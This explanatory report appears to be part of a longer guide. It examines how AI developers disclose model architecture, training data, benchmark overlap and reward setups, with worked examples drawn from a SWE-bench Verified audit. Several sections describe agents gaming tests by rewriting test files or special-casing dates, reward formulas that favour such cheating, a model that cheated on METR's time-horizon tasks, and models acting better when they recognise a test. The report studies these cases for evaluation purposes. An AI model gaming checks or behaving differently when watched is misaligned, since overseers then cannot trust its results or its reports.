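DeepSeek's grades also need a caveat, because its technical report describes a preview version of V4 Pro from 24 April 2026. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the official version, V4-Pro-0813, followed on 13 August. The report is therefore firm evidence only for the preview, and anyone citing a test of V4 Pro should state which version was tested.

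Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Olmo 3 are still ungraded on architecture because grading requires searching each model's own documents. Anthropic's and Google's past practice gives little reason to expect much disclosure from them, but anyone can read Olmo 3's design from its public parameters and code.

### Estimates from outside

When a developer withholds these numbers, outsiders try to infer them. The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for many models. Wan and colleagues used these estimates to identify the models that probably needed the most compute, but they describe that ranking as conjecture.

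One way to estimate a model's size is from its speed. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, so generation speed and memory bandwidth together give a rough estimate of how many bytes it reads. V4 Pro is a useful test because its size is known. Its 28 billion active expert parameters take up half a byte each and the other 21 billion active parameters about one byte each, or about 35 gigabytes in all. Someone who measured those 35 gigabytes perfectly but didn't know the precision would get 70 billion active parameters if they assumed four bits, 35 billion if they assumed eight, and 17.5 billion if they assumed sixteen, when the correct number is 49 billion. They also couldn't work out the total of 1.6 trillion parameters from the measurement, since the chip reads only about 3% of them for each token. Real estimates are even less certain, because providers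 process many users' requests together and don't disclose how.

Training compute is even harder to estimate. OpenAI puts Astra's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, the open-ended top bracket on the European form. If Astra had 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the formula in the table would give 3 × 10²⁴ operations. With 500 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, it would give 1.5 × 10²⁶, fifty times as many. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but neither conflicts with OpenAI's summary.

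### How much an evaluator needs to know

For someone evaluating an agent, the most useful details are probably the model's numerical precision and the teacher models used to train it. The parameter count is much less useful, though many people try to guess it.

The precision of a model's parameters matters when the evaluator and the customers use different copies of the model. An evaluator might test the calendar agent on DeepSeek's own service, while a customer runs it through another host that has rounded the parameters further. DeepSeek prepared the model for the four-bit rounding on its own service by simulating it during post-training and by using the real four-bit parameters whenever the model generated attempts in reinforcement learning. If another host rounds the parameters further without retraining the model, the model will not have adapted to the extra rounding.

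DeepSeek quantifies one loss in this method. Rounding the scores that the attention index uses to select entries preserved 99.7% of the selections, which means about three misses each time it selects 1,024 entries. This is probably harmless for a small library, but an evaluator would want to test it on a large one, where a single distant line can matter.

Even at the same precision, a model may give different answers on two hosts. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits, and that order often depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. DeepSeek wrote its software so that a token's output is bit-for-bit identical regardless of what else is in the batch. An evaluator who reruns a failed attempt on another host and sees it succeed has to consider whether the change of host made the difference.

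Teachers matter because a model can learn a bad habit without ever being rewarded for it. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro to minimise a weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers:

Loss = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

Here D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from those of teacher *i*, and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. The student generates the text itself, and training pulls its probabilities towards the teachers'. If the coding teacher had learned to pass tests by treating the dates in them as special cases, the student's loss would fall as it learned the same trick, even if no grader ever scored the student's code. DeepSeek doesn't report that this happened, but an evaluator who knows about the coding teacher has a reason to try the calendar agent on dates that its tests don't contain. An evaluator of Astra could sensibly start with the known faults of GPT-5.4,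 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but nobody outside OpenAI can look up the faults of the models it left unnamed.

The parameter count is a poor guide even to benchmark scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares a newer base model, which has 8 or 16 billion active parameters, with V4 Pro's base model, which has 49 billion. DeepSeek reports that the newer model comes close to V4 Pro or beats it on several reasoning and coding benchmarks, though V4 Pro leads by 51.5 to 45.2 on a test of long texts. An older base model, V3.2, has less than half as many total parameters as V4 Pro but beat it by 63.9 to 59.2 on one coding benchmark. Factual recall depends more on size. On a test of short factual questions, V4 Pro's base model scored 55.2 and the much smaller V4 Flash scored 30.1. All these scores come from DeepSeek's internal evaluations.

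An evaluator who has already run the calendar agent doesn't need to predict its score. To check whether the agent passed by rewriting the tests, the evaluator can compare the test files from before and after the run. This comparison is the same whether the model has 16 billion or 500 billion active parameters.

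## Disclosing the training data

Developers rarely disclose whether their training data included a particular text, such as the volunteer's fix to the calendar library, although many publish several pages about the data. A developer can disclose at least ten separate facts about its training data, each without the others.

### Ten facts about the data

The summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data that OpenAI wrote for the European Union shows how this works.

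| Fact | What an outsider could do with it | What OpenAI discloses for Astra | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Look up a particular website or code repository | Common Crawl by name, everything else by kind | General |
| Acquisition method | Recognise the crawler and block it | A crawler called GPTBot, with crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Specific |
| Licence | Ask the rights holder about the terms | "Broad partnerships" with unnamed third parties | General |
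| Size | Estimate the computing power used in training | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | General |
| Language and domain mix | Predict weak spots | "Strong English coverage", without percentages | General |
| Filtering | Apply the same filter to the same source | Kinds of filter, and a US government list of piracy sites | General |
| Synthetic data | Check the models that wrote it for faults | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed models | General |
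| User data | Find out whether it includes their own chats | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, depending on settings | General |
| Cut-off date | Choose test tasks too new to be in the data | 6 August 2026 | Specific |
| Overlap with tests | Correct a benchmark score | Nothing | None found |

The form has no question about overlap with tests, so OpenAI could have answered everything in full without mentioning it.

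Even the two specific answers are incomplete. For the cut-off, OpenAI says that "some data" were collected no later than 6 August, which strictly leaves the rest undated. The crawl period begins more than two years before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Either someone else did the early crawling or the dates refer to something other than collection, and OpenAI doesn't explain which.

Suppose the volunteer fixed the leap-year bug in April 2026. Astra's data include source code, and the crawl ran until May, so the fix could easily be among them, but readers can't tell from the summary. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, might have helped, because anyone can search its dated versions. But the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found that most developers who name Common Crawl leave out the version. The lab also reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries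 assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had listed the websites it crawls, even though developers are asked to do so on the form.

The ten facts can also overlap in the data itself. Test material can enter as user data if someone pastes a benchmark task and its solution into Codex, or as synthetic data if the model that writes the examples has memorised the solution. Synthetic text can also enter unintentionally. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's observation that some web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. Both statements can be true, and answering "Did you use synthetic data?" with only yes or no would leave one of them out.

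### The index results on data

Wan and colleagues scored the 13 companies separately on disclosing how they acquired their data and on disclosing its properties. The companies averaged 31% on the 12 indicators for acquisition, which cover sources, crawling, licences, paid human work, user data and synthetic data. They averaged 15% on the five indicators for properties, the lowest result for any subdomain. Those five cover the data's size, its mix of languages and domains, third-party access, and a description detailed enough to replicate the data. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on properties.

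IBM passed all 17 indicators, and without it both averages fall, to 25% and 8%. The other 12 companies earned five of a possible 60 points for properties of their training data. Four of those points were for size (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Writer), and Writer also earned the fifth. Size is therefore almost the only property of training data that companies other than IBM disclose, probably because a token count sounds impressive and reveals little, whereas a list of sources could help someone suing over copyright.

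AI21 Labs is the clearest case of partial disclosure in the index. It passed 11 of the 12 indicators on data acquisition and none of the five on data properties, so a reader can learn how the company gets its data but not how much there is or what languages it is in.

Not even IBM adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which differs from the other nine facts because a developer has to calculate it. A developer knows its sources from collecting the data, but it learns the overlap only by comparing the data with a particular test. Some of the 13 companies may never have made that comparison, so they would have had no figure to disclose. Twelve of them still published scores for their models' capabilities, and readers can't correct those scores for overlap.

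### How overlap inflates a score

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks, 100 of which were in a model's training data along with their solutions. The figures below are invented.

| Tasks | Number | Success rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Not in the training data | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| All | 500 | 67% | 335 |

The developer reports 67%, but a customer with new problems should expect 60%. In general,

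Reported score = p + s(q − p)

where p is the success rate on unseen tasks, q is the rate on tasks from the training data and s is the share of tasks that overlap. The inflation here is 0.2 × 35, or seven points. A rival model with no overlap and a score of 64% would rank lower on this benchmark and do better on new work.

A reader can't work out the 60% from the 67% alone. A model would also score 67% if 10% of the tasks overlapped and it solved all of those and 63% of the rest, or if 40% overlapped and it solved 90% of those and 52% of the rest. A useful disclosure therefore gives the share of tasks that overlap and separate scores for the overlapping tasks and the rest. Even then, the gap between the two scores doesn't measure memory alone, because popular bug fixes get copied more often and may also be easier.

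### Three ways to look for overlap

The most direct way to check whether test tasks overlap with the training data is to compare the texts. A program takes every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens in a test task and searches the training data for it. If enough runs match, the program counts the task as overlapping. Only someone who has the data can do this, which usually means the developer.

Matching misses anything reworded. The correct rule for leap years is a good illustration:

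`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the longest stretch without `year` is six tokens. A copy of the library that calls the variable `y` therefore shares at most six consecutive tokens with this line, although the fix is identical. The method misses that copy, and it misses translations and paraphrases for the same reason. It also produces false alarms, because many unrelated programs contain this exact rule.

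An outsider without the training data can instead compare a model's score on old tasks with its score on tasks that are unpublished or appeared after the model's cut-off date. A large drop suggests memory helped with the old tasks. But the new tasks may be harder, or they may resemble old ones so closely that memory still helps. The comparison also depends on an accurate cut-off date, so the vague wording in OpenAI's summary matters.

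Small samples also make inflation hard to detect. In the invented example, the score on 50 new tasks would vary by about seven points through chance alone, as much as the inflation itself. An evaluator would need roughly 300 new tasks to detect a seven-point drop at two standard errors. Few people can write that many realistic coding tasks for every model release.

A memorisation probe uses existing tasks. The evaluator gives the model part of a task, perhaps only its identification number, and asks for the rest word for word. An exact answer is strong evidence that the model has seen the task, provided nobody could have guessed the answer. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can do better on a task it has seen without being able to recite it, and because another prompt might have worked. Probes also can't show how much of a benchmark a model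 has seen unless someone runs them on every task.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks much like fixing the calendar bug. Each comes from a real problem that volunteers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and discarded the unsuitable ones. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but eighteen months after publishing it, OpenAI stopped using it and advised other developers to do the same.

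OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the claim in its title. The one about training data is that every frontier model OpenAI tested had seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in training.

OpenAI established this with memorisation probes. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and volunteers' fix, and had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

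Those examples differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to a username check in Django, a web framework, down to the line numbers. It had received only a task number, from which nobody could guess the fix. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django task, about missing usernames, and wrote the exact fix. A good programmer might have guessed most of it, but the fix also covers missing passwords, which the fragment doesn't mention.

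The example for Opus 4.5 is weaker than OpenAI suggests. Opus recited word for word several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, including a comment. But the volunteers' fix deleted those lines and added nothing in their place. Reciting them shows that Opus had seen the old code, which every model receives when it attempts the task. The question also told Opus which behaviour the fix stopped. OpenAI may have better transcripts for Opus 4.5, but this one doesn't show that the model had seen the solution.

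The audit also doesn't show how far the scores were inflated. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so s in the formula above can't be calculated. One rough indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the information provided. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, while the best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses. For one of them, though, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the task description didn't specify.

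The audit's other finding is about the tests, and it doesn't depend on whether any model had seen the tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
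| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, and the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

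Of the two defects, overlap raises scores and flawed tests lower them by rejecting correct work. They also interact, because a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that an equally skilled model would fail without having memorized it. A score well above 84% would therefore be a reason to suspect overlap.

This matters for safety as well as for advertising. OpenAI uses progress on such tasks in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its evaluations of autonomy. If the training data overlaps with such a test, the model may look more capable than it is, which might trigger precautions too early. Underestimating a model is more dangerous, and may happen when the tests themselves are flawed.

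The overlap would have been exposed sooner if developers had reported, at each model's release, how much of the benchmark was in the training data, with separate scores for the tasks inside and outside it. OpenAI had both the benchmark and its own training data from August 2024, so it could have compared them for its own models without outside help. Anthropic and Google could have done the same, since the benchmark is public.

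A list of the code repositories in the training data, with the date of each copy, would have been a decent second-best option. Outsiders could have checked it against the 12 projects and seen which fixes were old enough to be included. A cut-off date alone shows only that a model could have seen a fix. Adding canary strings to the benchmark's files would not have helped much either. Developers can use these unique markers to filter test material out of their data, but the original fixes are in the projects' own repositories, which don't contain the markers.

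None of these disclosures would have revealed the flawed tests, which were public all along. Engineers had to read the tests closely to find the flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after its probes found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no complete fix reproduced word for word. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

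### Grades for the comparison set

Alongside the grades, the table includes an outside opinion from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which gives each summary on the European form a letter grade for transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether the people affected can find and understand them). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method.

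| Model | Grade on training data | Most specific disclosure | Lab's grades for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Crawler name and cut-off date | C+ and D+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General (provisional) | Not yet determined | Evaluation under way |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Ungraded | Not yet determined | Not listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 33 trillion tokens | D+ and D+ |
| Olmo 3 | Specific | The data themselves | Not listed |

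DeepSeek gives an exact size for V4 Pro's training data, while OpenAI gives only an open-ended bracket, yet DeepSeek's summary got the lower grade for transparency. The lab grades only the form, and the figure of 33 trillion is in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek discloses less than OpenAI about its sources. Its V4 model card divides the pre-training data into two categories, the first of which is publicly available information on the internet, a description that would fit nearly any language model.

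The grade for Opus 5.5 is provisional because it is based on the fact that a summary exists and on Anthropic's disclosures about closely related models. AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for the previous model grades of C and D+. According to the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic named no dataset except Common Crawl, and listed neither the services that supplied user data nor the models that generated synthetic data. OpenAI at least gives examples of both. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model of the same generation as Opus 5.5, in much the same "proprietary mix" wording as the Opus 5 system card.

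Anthropic used to give slightly more detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the equivalent passage for Claude 4, which mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors, both absent from the passage for Sonnet 5.5.

Grading Argon requires a full search of its model card, which Google revised on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's list of model cards. Google's (2026) summary for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggests that the grade will be "general", because it gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 and describes the languages as "representative of the internet in general".

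Olmo 3 is the only one of the five that lets an outsider settle the question about the calendar library. Anyone with enough storage can search its training data for the volunteer's fix, and for the same rule with the variable renamed. They can also run the matching procedure against any benchmark, including one created after Ai2 trained the model, and recalculate a published score without the overlapping tasks. They can count the languages, or check whether a filter removed what Ai2 intended. Because the training code is also public, a well-funded laboratory could remove the volunteer's code from the data, retrain the model and see whether the agent still fixes the bug.

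Evaluators of DeepSeek V4 Pro have no training data to search, but they can run as many memorisation probes as their hardware allows. With Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon, they have to send probes through the developer's service. A safeguard there may stop a model from reciting text it has memorised, and the result would then look the same as that of a model that had never seen the text.

Even with Olmo 3's public training data, matching misses a thorough paraphrase of the fix. Finding the fix among trillions of tokens also shows only that the model could have learned it, not that the agent relied on it. But an evaluator who finds it knows to replace the calendar bug with another task. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek has the training data to make the same check for those companies' models.

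## Disclosing the reward setup

An agent that learned in training to make tests pass may repair the calendar library properly or do only enough to pass the tests. The reward setup is the best evidence of which behavior the developer encouraged. A full account covers the sources of the tasks, the environments in which the model attempted them, the graders, the formula that combined their scores, the update algorithm, the computing power used, and any reward hacking the developer found.

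### From a task to an update

To train a model to fix bugs, a developer needs thousands of bugs for it to practise on. It can collect real ones that volunteers have already fixed, pay engineers to write new ones, or break working code on purpose. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) used about 6,000 examples based on SWE-smith, a public collection of coding tasks, and released the whole procedure, including how the data was cleaned. Reinforcement learning on these examples raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. Because the tasks are public, readers can check whether they include bugs from the 12 projects in that benchmark. Without that check, they couldn't tell whether the model had become better at fixing bugs in general or had mostly practised on the projects in the test.

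Each task also needs an environment. For a bug-fixing task, this is a copy of the code, some tools such as a file editor and a command line, and limits on what those tools can access. It is useful to know whether the model could read or edit the test files, or download the corrected library. If it could, some attempts probably got full marks by doing so, and training then made such attempts more frequent.

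The environment can include the harness too. He et al. describe a shift towards training a model through the same harness that customers will use. Earlier training frameworks generally required developers to write a separate agent loop inside the training software. An evaluator who tests the calendar agent in the customers' harness would want to know whether the model was trained in it.

A grader then scores the attempt. Tests run the changed code, and rule checks compare an answer with a known one or confirm that it has the right format. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to give an answer a numerical score. A model judge is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it using written instructions. Models can fool judges as well as tests. For example, a judge that reads only the agent's closing message may give high marks to a confident description of a fix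 that doesn't work. An outsider therefore needs to know both the type of grader and what the tests covered, or what the judge read and which instructions it had.

With several graders, the developer needs a formula to combine their scores, and the weights can matter more than the list of graders. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.1 for editing a test file. Even if both graders work perfectly, the formula still rewards cheating, because a model that passes by editing the file scores 0.9 and one that fails without editing it scores 0.

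The update algorithm turns rewards into changes to the parameters, but its name alone leaves much unspecified. GRPO, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, but one attempt by an agent can produce several training samples if the harness summarises a long context or hands part of the work to a second agent. In the coding runs by He and colleagues, only 36% of attempts produced a single sample, and the average was 2.4. Each sample inherited the reward of the whole attempt.

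Suppose one attempt succeeds (reward 1) and the software splits it into three samples, while another fails (reward 0) and stays whole. The average reward is 1/2 if the software counts attempts and 3/4 if it counts samples, so the same failure is either 1/2 or 3/4 below average. He et al. found two public frameworks that count attempts and two that count samples. They argue for counting attempts, because how the software happens to split the text shouldn't change what the model learns. Under either rule, if an agent passes by rewriting a test, training reinforces every part of that attempt, including the rewrite.

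The amount of computing power used for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much the rewards could have shaped a model. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU hours to train V3, which shares a base model with R1, and only about 5,000 of those hours went to post-training. According to Stanford CRFM, it then used about 100,000 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning without first being given worked examples, 5,000 on preparing data and 41,000 on R1 itself. Together, these equal about 5% of the V3 total. OpenAI's disclosure for o3 is much vaguer. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company claims to have "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in training compute for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't disclose the baseline for that increase.

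The last part is the reward hacking that the developer found. A useful entry describes the trick, how often it occurred, how the developer detected it and what the developer changed. The detection rate is especially important for hard tasks. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes, and d the chance that the developer catches a cheat and gives it zero. If uncaught cheats always pass, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever

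1 − d > p

To remove the advantage of cheating, a developer has to catch 10% of cheats if honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and 95% of cheats if honest attempts pass 5% of the time. If a developer discloses only that it monitors for reward hacking, readers can't tell whether the monitoring was good enough.

### The reward for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published an unusually complete reward for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, in its paper in the journal *Nature*. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, it is

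Reward = accuracy + format + language

The accuracy reward depends on whether the answer is right. A rule compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and test cases check a program. The format reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. The language reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added it because the model tended to mix languages. For open-ended requests, a score from a reward model replaces the accuracy reward.

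Suppose DeepSeek had applied this reward to the calendar bug. An attempt passes every test and uses the right format, and 380 of the 400 words in its reasoning are English. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its reward is 1 + 1 + 380/400, or 2.95.

That number means little until GRPO compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same task:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

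Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more frequent and behaviour with a negative advantage less frequent. In an invented group of four attempts, the mean reward is 2.45 and the standard deviation is 0.53.

| Attempt | Accuracy | Format | Language | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.95 | +0.95 |
| Code that treats the tests' dates as special cases | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | +1.04 |
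| Wrong fix | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.85 |
| Wrong fix with mixed-language reasoning | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 | −1.14 |

The cheating attempt gets the highest reward because the correct fix scores lower for having 20 foreign words in its reasoning. All four attempts got the format point, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Most of the gap between good and bad attempts comes from accuracy, which for code means whatever the test cases check. An outsider who knows every term in this formula still can't tell whether it rewarded cheating, because that depends on the tests.

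DeepSeek did disclose two useful decisions about rewards. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In the last stage of R1's training, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Anyone training a similar model can learn of a specific danger from these disclosures, which took DeepSeek very little effort to make.

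### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of a reward report into a template with six sections and 26 fields.

| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system; dates when the reward is in use; contact; further resources |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, and why learning suits it better than fixed rules; metrics in the reward; metrics monitored but left out of it; known failure modes |
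| Institutional interface | Roles the system takes over; people affected; explanations it offers; ways to contest its decisions |
| Implementation | Reward; environment; measurement; algorithm; data flow; limitations; engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | Test environment; results before deployment; how far those results apply afterwards; required standards |
| System maintenance | Reporting schedule; update triggers; changelog |

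The template covers most of the seven parts of a reward setup, but its detailed fields omit the computing power spent on the rewards, even though a summary of the template lists a "computation footprint" under institutional interface. The template also covers a subject developers rarely discuss, the metrics they monitor but deliberately keep out of the reward. For the calendar agent, one such metric might be the share of attempts that change a test file. A developer has good reason to leave it out, because once the metric affects the reward, the model can learn to get around the measurement, and the developer loses an independent check.

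Gilbert and colleagues want developers to revise the report after deployment because they expect a system's effects to change. They distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback occurs within a task, as when the calendar agent reads an error message and tries a different edit. Behaviour feedback changes the model, for instance when its developer retrains it on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system. If the calendar library's volunteers notice that agents write code to suit the visible tests, they may start keeping some tests private, and the developer's original assumptions about the environment will no longer hold, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

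The maintenance section sets a schedule for revisions and lists events that trigger an earlier one, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from an affected group with the power to call for an audit. The changelog records each update and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their format and others.

"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" uses as its main example BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. The chatbot's Reward Report, written in correspondence with its designers, raised questions that a model card would probably have missed, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make Meta take it offline.

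The BlenderBot 3 example also shows how poorly the template fits a modern coding agent. Gilbert and colleagues treat a conversation as the environment, where the state is the text so far, the actions are the model's replies, and the reward can be a user's thumbs-up. A coding agent with a command line works in an environment that may contain the tests used to grade it, but the template has no field for whether the model can read or change them. A careful developer could mention this under "environment", but others could complete the form without considering it.

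The template is also designed for a system shaped by one reward function, perhaps with several terms. This doesn't fit DeepSeek V4 Pro, which learned to imitate specialist models, each with its own rewards. A report covering only V4 Pro could correctly describe the imitation loss without mentioning the test suites used to train the coding specialist. A version for agents would need an entry for each teacher and each family of environments. It should also record whether graders read the chain of thought, and how often each known trick occurred in this training run. The existing field on failure modes covers only known instances in the same domain and how the system avoids them.

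### What the transparency index asks

Three of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index come close to covering the reward setup. Wan and colleagues define them as disclosure of all stages of the model's development, the learning objective of each stage, and the capabilities the company optimised for during post-training. The index's sample answer on objectives describes one stage with the words "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". A company could therefore earn the point for objectives with one such sentence per stage, without mentioning a task or a grader.

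Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek-R1 the points for disclosing its training stages and objectives. The disclosure shows where rewards were used. According to DeepSeek, it first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning for reasoning. It collected good outputs from that model, retrained the base model on them together with other data, and finished with more reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests.

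OpenAI's o3 failed all three indicators. On capabilities, OpenAI pointed to a launch post that described the model as strong in coding, mathematics, science and visual perception. Stanford CRFM rejected the answer because it didn't disclose what OpenAI had optimised for. The distinction matters because a model may be good at fixing Python bugs either because it is good at reasoning or because its developer trained it on thousands of Python bugs. In the second case, a high score on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence that the model will do well in other languages.

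Anthropic's Claude 4 also failed on disclosing training stages and objectives. Anthropic had named human feedback, the training of selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, its method of training a model with a set of written principles. It objected that each stage "has numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out". Stanford CRFM acknowledged that general-purpose models have many explicit and implicit objectives, but withheld the point. Anthropic's objection is a reasonable argument against listing every objective, but a developer could still group them. For example, a developer with ten thousand training environments could disclose that it used tests for grading in 60% of them and a model judge in the rest.

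Another indicator, counted in the training data score, is also relevant to reward models. It covers whether a company discloses the instructions it gave the people who created data for it. Those people may include the ones whose preferences a reward model learns, in which case their instructions are the closest thing to a written definition of the reward. OpenAI and DeepSeek both scored zero on this indicator.

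### Grades for the five models

None of the three closed models has a grade above "general".

| Model | Grade on reward setup | Most useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General | Automated graders do not see the chain of thought |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General (provisional) | Not yet determined |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Ungraded | Not yet determined |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | The specialists' training method and the loss that combines them |
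| Olmo 3 | Specific | Public training data and code |

"General" is the fairer grade for V4 Pro, though its disclosure is close to "specific". DeepSeek names the algorithm, describes the kinds of grader and gives the formula that the final model was trained to minimise, so another laboratory could copy the method. But DeepSeek does not disclose the tests and rubrics, which matter more to an evaluator than the method. Without them, nobody outside DeepSeek can score an attempt at the calendar bug as DeepSeek would have scored it in training.

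OpenAI's grade is based on much less information. OpenAI states precisely what its graders don't receive as input, but not what they reward. The grade for Opus 5.5 is provisional because it relies on the Opus 5 system card, which describes the aim of post-training but not the graders. Argon can't be graded until Google's own documents have been searched.

Olmo 3 is again the exception, because its training data and code are available. An outsider can read how Ai2 calculated a reward and apply the same calculation to a new attempt. They could also write a deliberately bad fix for the leap-year bug and check whether it would have earned the full reward. This directly tests for one kind of reward hacking without requiring trust in the developer.

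### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these estimates as robust, and it has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

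The scoring rule can matter a lot. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six.

| Treatment of the six cheated attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Tasks of this length exceed the model's horizon under the strictest rule but not under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate moves the 50% point a long way.

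OpenAI could help explain the cheating by disclosing the reward setup. If the training environments had the same loopholes as METR's tasks and the graders missed them, the cheating would look like a learned habit, and customers should expect it wherever a similar loophole exists. If OpenAI had found and penalised those tricks, the cheating would be more surprising, and evaluators would have to ask whether the penalty had taught the model to cheat less visibly. A list of known tricks would also help METR look for cheats its reviewers missed.

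None of this would make one of the three estimates correct, because the right scoring rule depends on the question. A customer who wants to hand over a task and get a genuine result should count cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be may find that estimate too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it. Finding out requires closing the loophole and running the task again, even if the developer has fully disclosed the rewards.

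### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably in a test. The measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI, so a developer can't assume that a figure from an early version of a model still applies at release. Because the run was experimental, it doesn't establish the rate for any released model.

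This matters if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test, m its rate of misconduct when it doesn't, and m₀ its rate when it does. An evaluator then measures

Measured misconduct = (1 − a) × m + a × m₀

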